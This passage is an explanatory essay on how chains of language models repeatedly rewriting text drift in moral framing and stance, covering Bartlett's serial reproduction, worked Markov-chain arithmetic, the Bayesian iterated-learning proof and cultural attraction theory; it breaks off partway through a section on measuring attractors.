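# What chains of language models rewriting text reveal about the moral framings they drift toward

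## What a transmission chain is and how small changes add up

A transmission chain is a sequence in which each participant receives only the previous participant's output and passes on a new version, as in the party game telephone. Psychologists have run chains with people for about a century, mostly to learn how stories and rumours change as they spread. Since 2023, researchers have also built chains out of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. One model rewrites a text, the next rewrites that version, and so on, sometimes for fifty or a hundred rounds. Texts that start with very different tones often end up with similar ones, and researchers disagree about why. This matters in practice because one model may now condense a news report and another adapt it for a new audience before any person reads it.

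Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran a plain version. They took a text written by a person and gave it to a model with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning. They then gave the result, with the same instruction, to a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the first exchange, and went on in this way for fifty rewrites. The rule is short:

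text(i+1) = model(instruction, text(i))

Here text(0) is the original, and each application of the rule is one step. Each step receives only the current text. If step 3 drops the word "cruel", nothing in the input to step 4 shows that it was there, and the word can return only if the model happens to produce it again.

Models usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same text and instruction can yield different rewrites. Researchers therefore run many chains from the same start. Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 texts, for every model and each of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition. Both teams kept the instruction the same throughout a chain, so any steady drift comes from repeating the same task.

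### Bartlett's stories

The method comes from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who called it serial reproduction. He ran his early experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them in *Remembering* in 1932. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person read that version and reproduced it 15 to 30 minutes later, and so on (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*). Bartlett argued in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 reissue) that a rumour or story reaches its settled form in a group through many people in succession, so studying one person's memory misses most of the process.

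His best-known material was a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", which his British readers found puzzling. Near the end, a wounded man falls down at sunrise and "something black came out of his mouth". In one chain, this became a black thing that rushed out, then a thing that flew out, then the man's soul fleeing black from his mouth, then his spirit leaving the world. The last version mentions only that he died. Each rewriter changed the passage only a little, making it slightly more familiar to an English reader.

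Other changes directly affected moral content. Many of the stories acquired a "moral" as people retold them, argumentative passages shrank to flat statements of conventional opinion, and some conclusions were reversed. Bartlett printed chains in full and used almost no statistics, for which later psychologists have criticised him. His chains show that such changes occur, but they are weak evidence of how often.

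Modern laboratories added controls. Acerbi, in *From storytelling to Facebook*, recruited 1,080 people and placed them in chains of three. For each of three kinds of content (negative, threatening and disgusting), half of the chains began with a short story containing that kind of detail and half with the same story but a neutral detail instead. Each participant read the text and then, on a new screen, rewrote it as if "retelling it to a friend". Coders counted how many of the original pieces of information survived. The negative and threatening versions kept more of this information than their neutral counterparts, but the disgusting version did not. Psychologists use the term content bias for the tendency to keep or pass on some kinds of content better than others. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*,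 review two decades of such work. They grant the usual objection that people outside the laboratory learn from many sources and seldom from a single predecessor, but answer that a simple design allows an experimenter to isolate one influence.

Bartlett's and Acerbi's participants worked from memory, whereas a model has the whole text in its input while it writes. Whatever drops out of a model chain is therefore lost in rewriting rather than forgotten, so the choice of instruction matters more than it did for Bartlett.

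### Framing and stance

Two properties of a text need separate names, because a chain can change one and leave the other alone. Stance is the position a text takes for or against something. Moral framing is the way a text presents an issue as a moral one, such as through harm, fairness, purity or rights, and with what emotion. Take the proposition that a town should close its paper mill, and three invented passages about it:

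> The mill is poisoning our children while the council looks on. Shut it down.

> Families on Mill Lane breathe the smoke and the profits go elsewhere. That is unfair, and the mill should close.

> On balance, the evidence favours closing the mill.

All three passages support closing the mill, but their moral framing changes. The first angrily appeals to harm, the second appeals to fairness with much less anger, and the third has no moral framing. The stance can also change while the framing stays the same. "Closing the mill would be cruel to two hundred families who depend on its wages" keeps the first passage's harm framing but opposes closure.

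An experimenter who records only stance would report that a chain running through the three passages had preserved the message perfectly. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measures stance on a five-point scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and lists framing and tone among the subtler attributes that researchers could study by extending its method.

### A worked example

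Suppose a researcher labels each version of a text as condemning if it presents the act it describes as morally wrong, or neutral if it reports the act without judgement. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each rewrite turns a condemning text neutral with probability 0.10 and a neutral text condemning with probability 0.02. The same arithmetic would apply to stance.

Start with 1,000 condemning texts. After one step 900 are still condemning, so a single-step test finds 90% preserved, which looks like a fairly faithful rewriter. Now run a second step. Of the 900, 90 turn neutral. Of the 100 that had already turned neutral, 2 turn back. That leaves 812. In general, if x is the share of condemning texts now, the share after the next step is

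0.90x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.02 + 0.88x

A further step leaves the share unchanged when x = 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from that value by 0.88, so the distance halves roughly every five and a half steps. The starting mixture affects how far the share moves but not where it ends up.

| Steps | Share condemning, all texts condemning at the start | Share condemning, all texts neutral at the start |
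|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 20 | 23% | 15% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% |

Someone who received only the texts from step 50 would have almost no way to tell which group began as condemnations.

The long-run split of 17% condemning and 83% neutral is this chain's stationary distribution, the spread of outcomes that a chain settles into and that further steps leave unchanged, even though individual texts keep changing. With 600 chains running, about 100 are condemning and 500 neutral at any moment. At the next step, about 10 of the 100 turn neutral and 10 of the 500 turn condemning, so the totals hold. Each chain keeps switching between the two framings, spending on average 10 steps in a row condemning and 50 neutral.

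The endpoint depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and hardly at all on their size. If both are cut to a tenth, to 0.01 and 0.002, the preservation rate in a single-step test rises to 99%, but the chain still ends at 17% condemning texts and takes about ten times as long to get there. If the first probability stays at 0.10 and the return probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the preservation rate for condemning texts is still 90%, but their long-run share is now one half. A single-step test can predict an endpoint only if it starts from every kind of text and records every kind of change.

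### Where real chains depart from the example

Liu and colleagues ran that fuller test on 112 debate propositions. One model call wrote an argument for a given stance on a proposition, and a second call read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. For each proposition, they recorded how often the second call picked each of the five stances, given each starting stance. Averaged over propositions and stances, none of the nine models recovered the starting stance more than 70% of the time under default settings.

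In a chain, the lopsidedness of the errors matters more than the average. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, "Agree strongly" came back unchanged 99.6% of the time and "Agree" only 14.7%, mostly because mild agreement returned as strong agreement. Almost nothing moved from strong to mild. If a chain repeated such a step, most texts would end up at the two ends of the scale. Liu and colleagues propose that experiment but did not run it. Their step also passes on only a label, from which the next call would have to write a new argument, so it is related to rewriting but may drift differently.

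Perez and colleagues compared texts after one step with texts after many, and in most conditions the two distributions differed significantly. Significant differences were more common when the instruction gave the model more freedom. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Someone who chose the less toxic model based on the first step would have picked the wrong one for a long chain.

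Some changes in a transmission chain are almost impossible to reverse. Once a model drops a vote count from the text, a later model can restore it only by a lucky guess. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about a library renovation, marked 26 pieces of information in it, and instructed each model to share the important parts with the next. After a hundred steps, 8.8 pieces survived on average, with most of the loss in the first twenty. If every piece had the same chance of being lost at every step, the number would have kept falling towards zero. Instead it levelled off at about nine, because a few pieces, such as the names of people and places, were almost never lost after the early steps, while hedges and supporting detail disappeared quickly.

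The two-label example also assumes that all condemning texts are equally likely to change label. But a furious text is probably further from neutral than a mildly reproachful one, and each rewrite depends on the whole text, which the label only summarizes. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, therefore treat each complete sentence as a separate state. The result is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. The starting sentence eventually stops affecting such a chain only if all starting sentences lead into one common set of sentences and the chain does not cycle through that set in a fixed rhythm. Geng and colleagues point out that neither condition is guaranteed for language models.

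Their experiments include a small example where the second fails. Qwen2.5-7B, set to always pick the most likely next word, turned "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue", then back again, and kept alternating. With random word choice, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. The wording can loop or wander indefinitely while the moral framing stays the same, as it does here, since neither version of the prologue sentence makes a moral judgement. To study moral content, it is more useful to check whether the labels settle, which may happen long before the words do.

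### Three processes that share a name

People use "models feeding on model output" for at least three different processes. The first is the frozen chain described so far, in which the models' weights, the numbers fixed in training, never change and only the text carries information from one step to the next. The second is a conversation between models. Each call normally receives the whole transcript, so the opening message is still available at turn forty and the rule at the start of this section does not apply. The two models may also drift together by replying to each other, which cannot happen in a chain. The third is retraining on model output, which changes the weights from one generation to the next and so changes the odds of every later rewrite. A result about one of these processes is at best weak evidence about the others.

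Even for frozen chains, the worked example doesn't settle the main dispute, which is why the figures describing how the chain moves are 0.10 and 0.02. Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that the endpoint reveals the model's prior, the probabilities it gave to different hypotheses before it received the text, as a theorem about chains of idealised learners would suggest. Another, which borrows from cultural attraction theory in anthropology, is that the endpoint is an attractor, a kind of content that repeated rewriting tends to produce from many starting points, whether or not the model has anything that could properly be called a prior. The third, which claims the least about the model, is that the endpoint results from the experiment's instructions and would move if the researcher asked for something else.

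## The view that chains reveal a model's prior

Of the three explanations, only the appeal to a prior has a proof behind it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning, a chain in which each learner infers a rule or belief from what the previous learner produced, then produces material for the next. They proved that, if the learners reason in a particular way, the beliefs in the chain settle into the learners' shared prior, whatever the first learner saw. They were studying language change, but they expected the result to apply to other things that people learn from one another, including "legends, religious concepts, and social norms".

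If language models behave like these learners, the proof explains why texts that start far apart end up alike. A researcher could also use a chain to find out which moral views a model leans towards before it reads anything. This would require only prompts, and the researcher would not have to rely on the model's answer to a direct question, which may be evasive.

### The proof

A learner receives a text d and considers a set of hypotheses h about what lies behind it. The learner's prior for a hypothesis is P(h). The likelihood P(d | h) is the probability that someone who holds h would write d. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after reading:

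P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d) is the probability of the text averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior, so a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 is adopted 70% of the time. The learner writes a new text, sampled according to the likelihoods under the adopted hypothesis. The next learner has the same prior and likelihoods and sees only that text.

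Now imagine many such chains running side by side, and suppose that at some step the learners' hypotheses happen to be spread exactly as the prior. The texts they write are then spread as P(d). The share of learners at the next step who adopt a given hypothesis h is the sum, over all texts, of the probability of the text times the probability of adopting h after reading it:

new share of h = Σ P(h | d) P(d)

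By Bayes' rule, P(h | d) P(d) equals P(d | h) P(h). Substituting gives

new share of h = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h) × Σ P(d | h) = P(h)

The last sum is 1 because it adds the probabilities of everything someone who holds h could write. So if the hypotheses at one step follow the prior distribution, those at the next step do too, which makes the prior the chain's stationary distribution.

Griffiths and Kalish showed that chains also reach the prior from other starting points. They recognised the process as a Gibbs sampler, a procedure statisticians use to draw samples of two linked quantities when they cannot easily draw both at once. The procedure draws each quantity in turn, given the current value of the other, and repeats. In the chain, a learner draws a hypothesis given the text it reads, then draws a new text given that hypothesis. Statisticians had already shown that the distance between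 a Gibbs sampler and its target shrinks geometrically, and the same holds for the chain, under the same two conditions as for the Markov chains described earlier.

The prior influences every step of the chain, while the first text counts as evidence only once. The amount of text passed on at each step doesn't change the long-run outcome. In a simulation with 260 possible languages, Griffiths and Kalish gave each learner between one and ten examples of the previous learner's speech. With more examples, a language lasted longer before the chain moved to another, but its long-run frequency still matched its prior. They also extended the result to a large population in which everyone learns from a randomly chosen member. Every version requires the learners to share one prior, which isn't the case when a chain mixes different models, or models with people.

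### A moral example

Suppose each learner reads a short account of some act and adopts one of two hypotheses, that the act is wrong or that it is not. The prior for "wrong" is 0.2. A learner who thinks the act is wrong writes a condemning text with probability 0.9. A learner who thinks it is not wrong does so with probability 0.2, perhaps because the story is grim however it is told. All other texts are neutral.

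The overall probability of a condemning text is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. A learner who reads one gives "wrong" a posterior of 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53. After a neutral text the posterior is 0.02 / 0.66, or about 0.03. From these figures we can work out how beliefs pass along the chain. If one learner thinks the act wrong, the next agrees with probability

0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.48

If one learner thinks it is not wrong, the next switches to "wrong" with probability

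0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.13

The probability of switching the other way is 0.52, so, as in the earlier worked example, the long-run share is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.52) = 0.20, which equals the prior.

| Steps | Share who think the act wrong, if the first learner was certain it was | Share who think the act wrong, if the first learner was certain it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 13% |
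| 2 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |

An experimenter cannot see these beliefs and has to label the texts, 34% of which condemn the act in the long run. To recover the 20% prior, the experimenter would need to know how often learners with each belief write condemning texts. Even in this ideal case, then, the mix of framings at the end of a chain depends on both the prior and how learners express their beliefs.

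Because the chains converge so quickly, the evidence given to the first learner soon stops affecting the result. Suppose the first learner had read a thorough and accurate investigation that proved the act wrong. Five steps later, the view that it was wrong would appear in a fifth of the chains, the same share as if the investigation had cleared everyone involved. Running a thousand more chains would give a better estimate of the prior but no information about the act. Agreement among many chains on a moral view is therefore no evidence that the view is correct, because they would have reached it anyway.

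Chains of language models do lose evidence in something like this way. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive puzzles with hidden rules. In one condition, a single model played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight copies played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight rounds had made about as much progress as the single player had after four. Changing the player did no harm in itself, and most of the loss came from writing notes based on earlier notes. Letting each writer also read the full record of earlier rounds recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the puzzles where the loss was largest. Liu connects the finding to Griffiths and Kalish's prediction that chains drift away from the evidence and towards what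 learners already expect. The experiment bears on the first part of that prediction. It did not measure what the models expected beforehand, so it does not show what the notes drifted towards.

### Learners who pick the likelier hypothesis

The proof covers learners who sample hypotheses from their posterior. To be right as often as possible, a learner would instead always choose the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability, which statisticians call maximising.

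In the moral example, the posterior for "wrong" is 0.53 after a condemning text and 0.03 after a neutral one, so a maximising learner thinks the act wrong if and only if the text it reads condemns it. A learner who thinks the act wrong writes a condemning text with probability 0.9, which leaves a 0.1 probability that the next learner does not think it wrong. A learner who does not think the act wrong writes a condemning text, and so changes the next learner's belief, with probability 0.2. The long-run share of learners who think the act wrong is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67.

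So every learner starts out thinking, at odds of four to one, that the act is not wrong, and yet two-thirds of them end up condemning it. The cause is that each learner rounds 53% up to certainty before passing the story on. Other priors give equally odd results:

| Prior for "wrong" | Long-run share, learners who sample | Long-run share, learners who maximise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 67% |
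| 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 100% |

Priors between about 0.18 and 0.89 all lead maximising learners to the same long-run share, because they never change which hypothesis a learner chooses after reading a given text. Within this range, the share depends only on how reliably each belief comes through in writing. With a prior just below 0.18, the share falls to zero. An observer could not tell from a chain of maximisers that settled at 67% whether the learners had begun by doubting that the act was wrong or by being fairly sure of it.

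Griffiths and Kalish found the same kind of plateau in a two-language example and described it as one way a chain can amplify a weak bias. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths showed how large the amplification can be in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Their toy languages have four meanings, each of which falls into one of four classes, like verbs in a conjugation. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. Only 4 of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and a weak prior preference for regularity gives those 4 a combined probability of about 2%. The researchers then calculated where chains of maximising learners would settle. If each learner heard ten examples, the fully regular languages took 58% of the long-run probability. If each heard only three, they took 84%, because learners who hear less depend more on the prior.

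Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths published a fuller version in 2007. In his lecture slides *Simulating Language*, Kirby concludes that a strong universal pattern need not come from a strong innate preference if learners pick the best hypothesis. If learners sample a hypothesis instead, a strong pattern does require a strong preference. The favoured option stays favoured in these models of language, but in the moral example the less likely belief wins. Unlike the toy languages, the moral example has an asymmetry in transmission, because "wrong" comes through in writing 90% of the time and "not wrong" only 80%.

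If nearly all of a model's chains lose their condemning language, the model may have a strong prior against condemnation, or a slight one that each step has exaggerated. We can't tell which from the endpoint unless we know what kind of learner the model is.

Nobody has clearly established whether language models sample or maximise. Their random choice of words looks like sampling, but the proof is about sampling whole hypotheses, and a model that varies its wording may still interpret a text the same way every time. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can be read as a form of maximising. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also treats the maximising learner as the closest match for a shallow network. But both comparisons concern networks that learn by changing their weights,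 and in a frozen chain the weights stay fixed.

### The test on people

Bartlett had claimed that stories drift towards what their tellers expect, but he had no independent measure of what his readers expected before they read "The War of the Ghosts". In 2007, Kalish, Griffiths and a colleague reported an experiment on a task that had such a measure. A computer showed each participant a horizontal bar, and the participant set the height of a second bar to match a hidden rule linking width to height. After fifty practice trials with the correct answer shown each time, the participant did fifty more without it. Those last fifty answers became the next participant's practice trials, but the participants did not know this.

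The researchers put 288 undergraduates into 32 chains of nine. Eight chains began with a rule in which height rises steadily with width, eight with one in which it falls, eight with a U-shaped rule, and eight with random pairings. Earlier experiments had shown that people find the steadily rising rule the easiest to learn, so the theory predicted that chains would end there. Twenty-eight of the 32 chains did, most within a few people, even when the first participant had seen random pairings. Three ended on the falling rule and one had not settled.

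These results are good evidence that chains of people move towards an expectation that researchers had measured separately, but weaker evidence that the long-run frequencies equal the prior. Chains of sampling learners who gave the rising rule a prior of about 88% would produce similar results, but so would chains of maximising learners with a much milder preference. The experimenters thought they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had reached a stationary distribution.

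### The test on GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, using tasks that psychologists had already run as chains with people. In the simplest task, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked GPT-4 to predict how long he would live. If it predicted 78, a program picked a random age between 1 and 78 and put that age into a new prompt. This step assumes that a man who will live to 78 is equally likely to be met at any age up to then. After enough rounds, the distribution of predictions should match the model's prior over lifespans.

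For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 iterations, sampling from GPT-4's unadjusted word probabilities. A statistical comparison of the iterations suggested that chains settled after 1 iteration for coin flips, 2 for lifespans, 7 or 8 for judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene, and 11 for film takings. That left only one more iteration to check that the film chains had settled.

The priors recovered from GPT-4 looked much like the human ones. For everyday quantities such as baking times and the length of poems, the most common values matched. For coins, both people and GPT-4 drifted towards expecting nearly all heads or nearly all tails. The main exception was how long pharaohs reigned, which people tend to guess too high and GPT-4 guessed more accurately. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, because they had the human results only as published charts.

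They also tested whether a prior recovered this way predicts the model's other behaviour, as a real prior should. They asked GPT-4 a new set of questions about genes and proteins and compared its answers with those of three Bayesian calculations that differed only in their priors. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a flat prior, which favours no value over another. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlation was 0.79 for the recovered prior and 0.72 for the flat prior, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior did a little better overall, but the margin is too small to be strong evidence.

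The study used chains partly because GPT-4 tended to avoid direct predictions on sensitive subjects. Indirect questioning avoided this problem and produced, for instance, a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI. The method is attractive for moral questions because a model that answers "Is this wrong?" with a balanced summary of both sides might still lean one way over a long chain. However, the study did not test any moral quantities, only numbers and pairs of numbers.

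This experiment also differs from the rewriting chains in which moral framings shift. GPT-4 made only the inferences, while a program generated the data for the next round from a formula the researchers had chosen. Zhu and Griffiths therefore had to assume only that GPT-4 reasons roughly as a Bayesian would, an assumption they say needs further study. In a rewriting chain the model both reads and writes, and nobody knows the probabilities with which it does either.

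### Reading and writing by different standards

Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners use the same probabilities to interpret texts as to write them. This may not hold for commercial chatbots, because instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make a model write more mildly than the people whose texts it learned to interpret.

The moral example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the prior is still 0.2 and learners sample and interpret texts exactly as before, but they now write more mildly. A learner who thinks the act wrong condemns it only half the time, and a learner who does not think it wrong condemns it 5% of the time. Each reader takes a mild text as a sign that the previous writer saw nothing wrong. The chain settles at about 7%, roughly a third of the prior. An experimenter who read that endpoint as the prior would conclude that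 the model is far more permissive than it is, when part of the effect comes from readers misinterpreting mild writing at every step.

It is also unclear what the hypotheses in a rewriting chain are about. In Griffiths and Kalish's account, they concern the origin of the data. A model told to rephrase an angry passage about a paper mill has to work out at most what the writer thinks, not whether closing the mill is right. If it does this by Bayesian inference, the chain would settle on what the model expects writers to say about paper mills, which may differ a good deal from the model's own judgement of them. This expectation is at best a clue to the model's values, though it is still the right quantity for predicting how automated rewriting will change the news.

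### Whether a model has one prior

A more basic objection is that a language model has no single prior. It learned from the writing of millions of people and can write as a hospice nurse, a canon lawyer or an angry teenager, each with different moral expectations. On this view, a prompt selects a character, and the prior belongs to that character rather than to the model. The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior.

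Defenders can reply that a frozen chain keeps the weights and the instruction constant, so the instruction calls up the same mixture of characters at every step, and a mixture of priors is itself a prior. Suppose a model plays a strict character 20% of the time and a lenient one 80% of the time, and their priors that the act is wrong are 0.6 and 0.1. The combined prior is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and with the likelihoods from the original example, a chain of sampling learners would settle at that value.

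This works only if the model also infers the character from the text, so that a condemning passage makes the strict character more likely. If it picks a character at random each time, regardless of what it has just read, and then judges as that character would, the chain settles at about 0.17. The gap is small with these numbers, but 0.17 is not the prior of either character or of the mixture.

The view is harder to defend if the text itself keeps the model in the same character at each step. A sermon may come back as a sermon and a police report as a police report, however long the chain runs. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that a chain enters and never leaves a sink, and they note that a chain with several sinks ends up in one or another depending on where it began. In this case, each voice would have its own endpoint. An experimenter can check for this by starting chains on the same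 event in very different voices and seeing whether they converge. If they stay apart, the experimenter cannot read any one endpoint as the model's prior. If they converge, the objection is much weaker for that instruction, even though the model could play other characters under another.

Defenders can also point out that "prior" commits them to less than it seems to. Griffiths and Kalish recommend thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. That amount depends on everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and experience with other subjects, and the mathematics doesn't require the learner to hold an opinion. On this reading, a chain that loses its moral condemnation would show that the model needs a lot of prompting to keep writing as though something were wrong.

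That claim is defensible, but it makes the prior depend on the instruction, which affected the drift in Perez and colleagues' chains. A chain run on the instruction to rephrase gives, at best, the model's prior for rephrasing, and the same model may have a different prior when told to continue the story.

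## The view that chains reveal attractors

Cultural attraction theory, an older idea from anthropology, is the view that culture is stable largely because people transform what they receive in similar directions. If every model in a chain likewise tends to change a text in the same direction, the texts will gather around an attractor, whether or not the models hold any belief about its content. This explanation assumes much less than interpreting a chain's endpoint as a prior, which requires language models to reason roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Nobody has established that they do.

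### Stability without faithful copying

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber outlined the theory in 1996. It tries to explain how folktales and customs can last for centuries even though people rarely reproduce them accurately. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. If students copied exactly, the error would pass into their notes and on to anyone who read them. In practice, students who know the word correct it in their notes, which preserves the standard spelling.

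Shared perception can have the same effect. A child learning the word "red" hears people apply it to many shades. Human colour vision makes one region of red stand out, so children who have seen different samples end up with much the same idea of a typical red, rather than each settling on the first shade they saw or the average. No shade stands out in this way for words like "crimson", and people's ideas of them vary more.

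Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares the process to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone copies a note, then copies the copy, and so on, the page eventually turns black. Every later copy is then accurate, so anyone who saw only those copies would think the photocopier worked. Language models can mislead in the same way, because a model may preserve its own kind of text very well and other kinds badly. In the debate arguments described earlier, for example, GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong agreement and seldom preserved mild agreement.

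Sperber described an attractor as a statistical pattern that "does not physically 'attract' anything" (quoted in Buskell 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). If stories have an attractor, changes to them tend towards a certain form. Explaining the tendency means finding its causes, which the theory calls factors of attraction. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber 2024) distinguishes psychological factors, such as colour vision, from ecological ones, such as gravity and the shape of the local stone. These ecological factors help to explain why people around the world build dry stone walls in similar ways.

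In a chain of language models, the habits a model acquired in training correspond to the psychological factors, and the instruction is part of the environment. An attractor would therefore still count as one if it moved when the researcher changed the instruction. This makes the view easy to defend, but it also means we cannot tell from an attractor alone whether the model or the instruction produced it.

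Claidière and colleagues show that one variant can come to dominate another that reproduces itself equally well, if the other turns into it more often than the reverse. In their example, English speakers pronounce the borrowed Latin word "data" either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use leads to five more uses of the same pronunciation at the next step. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if only one speaker in a thousand starts with "day-ta", it accounts for 86% of uses after 40 steps and stays at that share.

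Morin (2011), in *When does psychology drive culture?*, argues that shared tendencies matter most when a chain is long and narrow, meaning that it passes through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others. Children's games about imaginary contagion, such as "cooties", pass from child to child, and a primary school replaces all its pupils about every six years, so only games that appeal to almost any child can last. A church with books, schools and missionaries, by contrast, can keep a much less intuitive doctrine alive.

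In a long chain of people, one person's quirk affects only one step, and later people may undo it, but a bias that everyone has acts at every step. When every participant is a copy of the same model, all of that model's habits act at every step, including habits that no other model has. So an attractor in one model's chains might be common to all language models or peculiar to that one, and we can only find out which by running chains with other models.

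### Selection or transformation

The main rival account comes from Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others who study culture with tools from population genetics. They hold that people copy fairly accurately and that culture changes mostly because people choose whom and what to copy. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, illustrate the difference with baby names and Cinderella. Parents choose a name from those already in use and pass it on unchanged, so some names spread and others die out. Storytellers don't repeat Cinderella word for word, but they keep putting back the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother.

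The two processes can look almost identical. Suppose that half the accounts of an event condemn it and half are neutral. In one town, people repeat every account faithfully, but repeat the neutral ones one and a half times as often. In another town, they repeat all accounts equally often, but one condemning account in five turns neutral at each retelling. Over three rounds, the share of condemning accounts falls from 50% to 40%, 31% and 23% in the first town, and to 40%, 32% and 26% in the second. The towns would differ clearly if every account condemned the event at the start, because the first town would have no neutral accounts to repeat, while the second would produce some in the first round.

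Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, uses simulations to show that either process, or both together, can drive a population to the same endpoint. A rise in some cultural form is therefore not evidence for one process over the other. Morin found that portrait painters increasingly showed sitters looking straight at the viewer, and explained this by the appeal of a direct gaze. Acerbi and Mesoudi objected that young painters might have copied the more successful portraits. Morin conceded that the data could not settle the matter, since the answer may depend on whether one counts portraits or painters.

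More detailed evidence can sometimes separate selection from transformation. Mesoudi cites a study of the sound holes in violins, which changed over several centuries from circles to the modern f-shape. The changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of workmanship, and makers seem to have copied the instruments that sounded better, which points to selection. Bloodletting, by contrast, looks like transformation, because in experiments stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting as people retold them.

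A model by Henrich and Boyd seemed to show that selection outweighs attraction. In the model, ideas about the moon drift towards one of two attractors, that it is a being with intentions or that it is a big rock. If people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who think it is a rock, everyone ends up thinking so, however strongly the other idea attracts them. In 2007, Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on two assumptions: that the favoured idea is itself an attractor, and that nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. Without these assumptions, both selection and attraction affect the outcome.

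Attraction theorists have also replied that the boundary between copying and changing is less clear than the rival account assumes. Morin points to medieval scribes, many of whose errors were attempts to correct a text. The same knowledge could lead a scribe to repair one passage and corrupt another. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case of attraction in which things reproduce themselves and almost never turn into anything else. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that "attraction" then covers every directional change in culture and adds nothing to existing theory, so they reserve the word for transformation. Claidière and Sperber still maintain that the two approaches make different, testable predictions.

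The design of a plain chain of language models settles much of this dispute, because each step receives one text and passes on one text. With no rival texts to choose between, any steady drift in whole texts has to come from transformation. Mesoudi considers this a limitation of most transmission chains, because they cannot show how important transformation is elsewhere. For example, an editor who asked a model for five versions of a story and printed the angriest would be selecting, and that could outweigh a drift towards mildness.

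The distinction also depends on what one counts as a unit. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story, the text as a whole changed, but names survived and hedges disappeared, which looks like selection if each piece of information is a unit. Acerbi and Mesoudi make the same point about human chains and doubt that there is one correct unit.

### Four meanings of "attractor"

Buskell finds that attraction theorists use "attractor" for four things: a tendency of individuals to change what they learn in a patterned way, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which a population settles. He uses a model of smoking that Claidière and Sperber published in 2007 to show that these do not always coincide. In the model, each new generation of smokers prefers to imitate people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, then shifts towards five or 25 a day.

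Without the preference for ten-a-day smokers, people cluster around five and 25, and all four meanings can agree. If the preference is strong, people cluster around ten even though nobody's learning pulls them there, so inferring the tendency from the cluster would give the wrong answer. Chains of language models without selection avoid that mistake, but the difference between an equilibrium and a cluster still matters for them, as the main attempt to measure attractors in model chains shows.

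### From a metaphor to a measurement

Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the equilibrium point towards which a chain may converge. One reason they give for this approach is that it avoids assuming language models have priors in the way people do. They scored each text on four measures. A classifier rated toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, from 0 to 1, and a standard sentiment tool rated positivity from −1 to 1. The Gunning fog index estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the proportion of difficult words. The fourth measure was length in characters.

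For each model, instruction and property, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score

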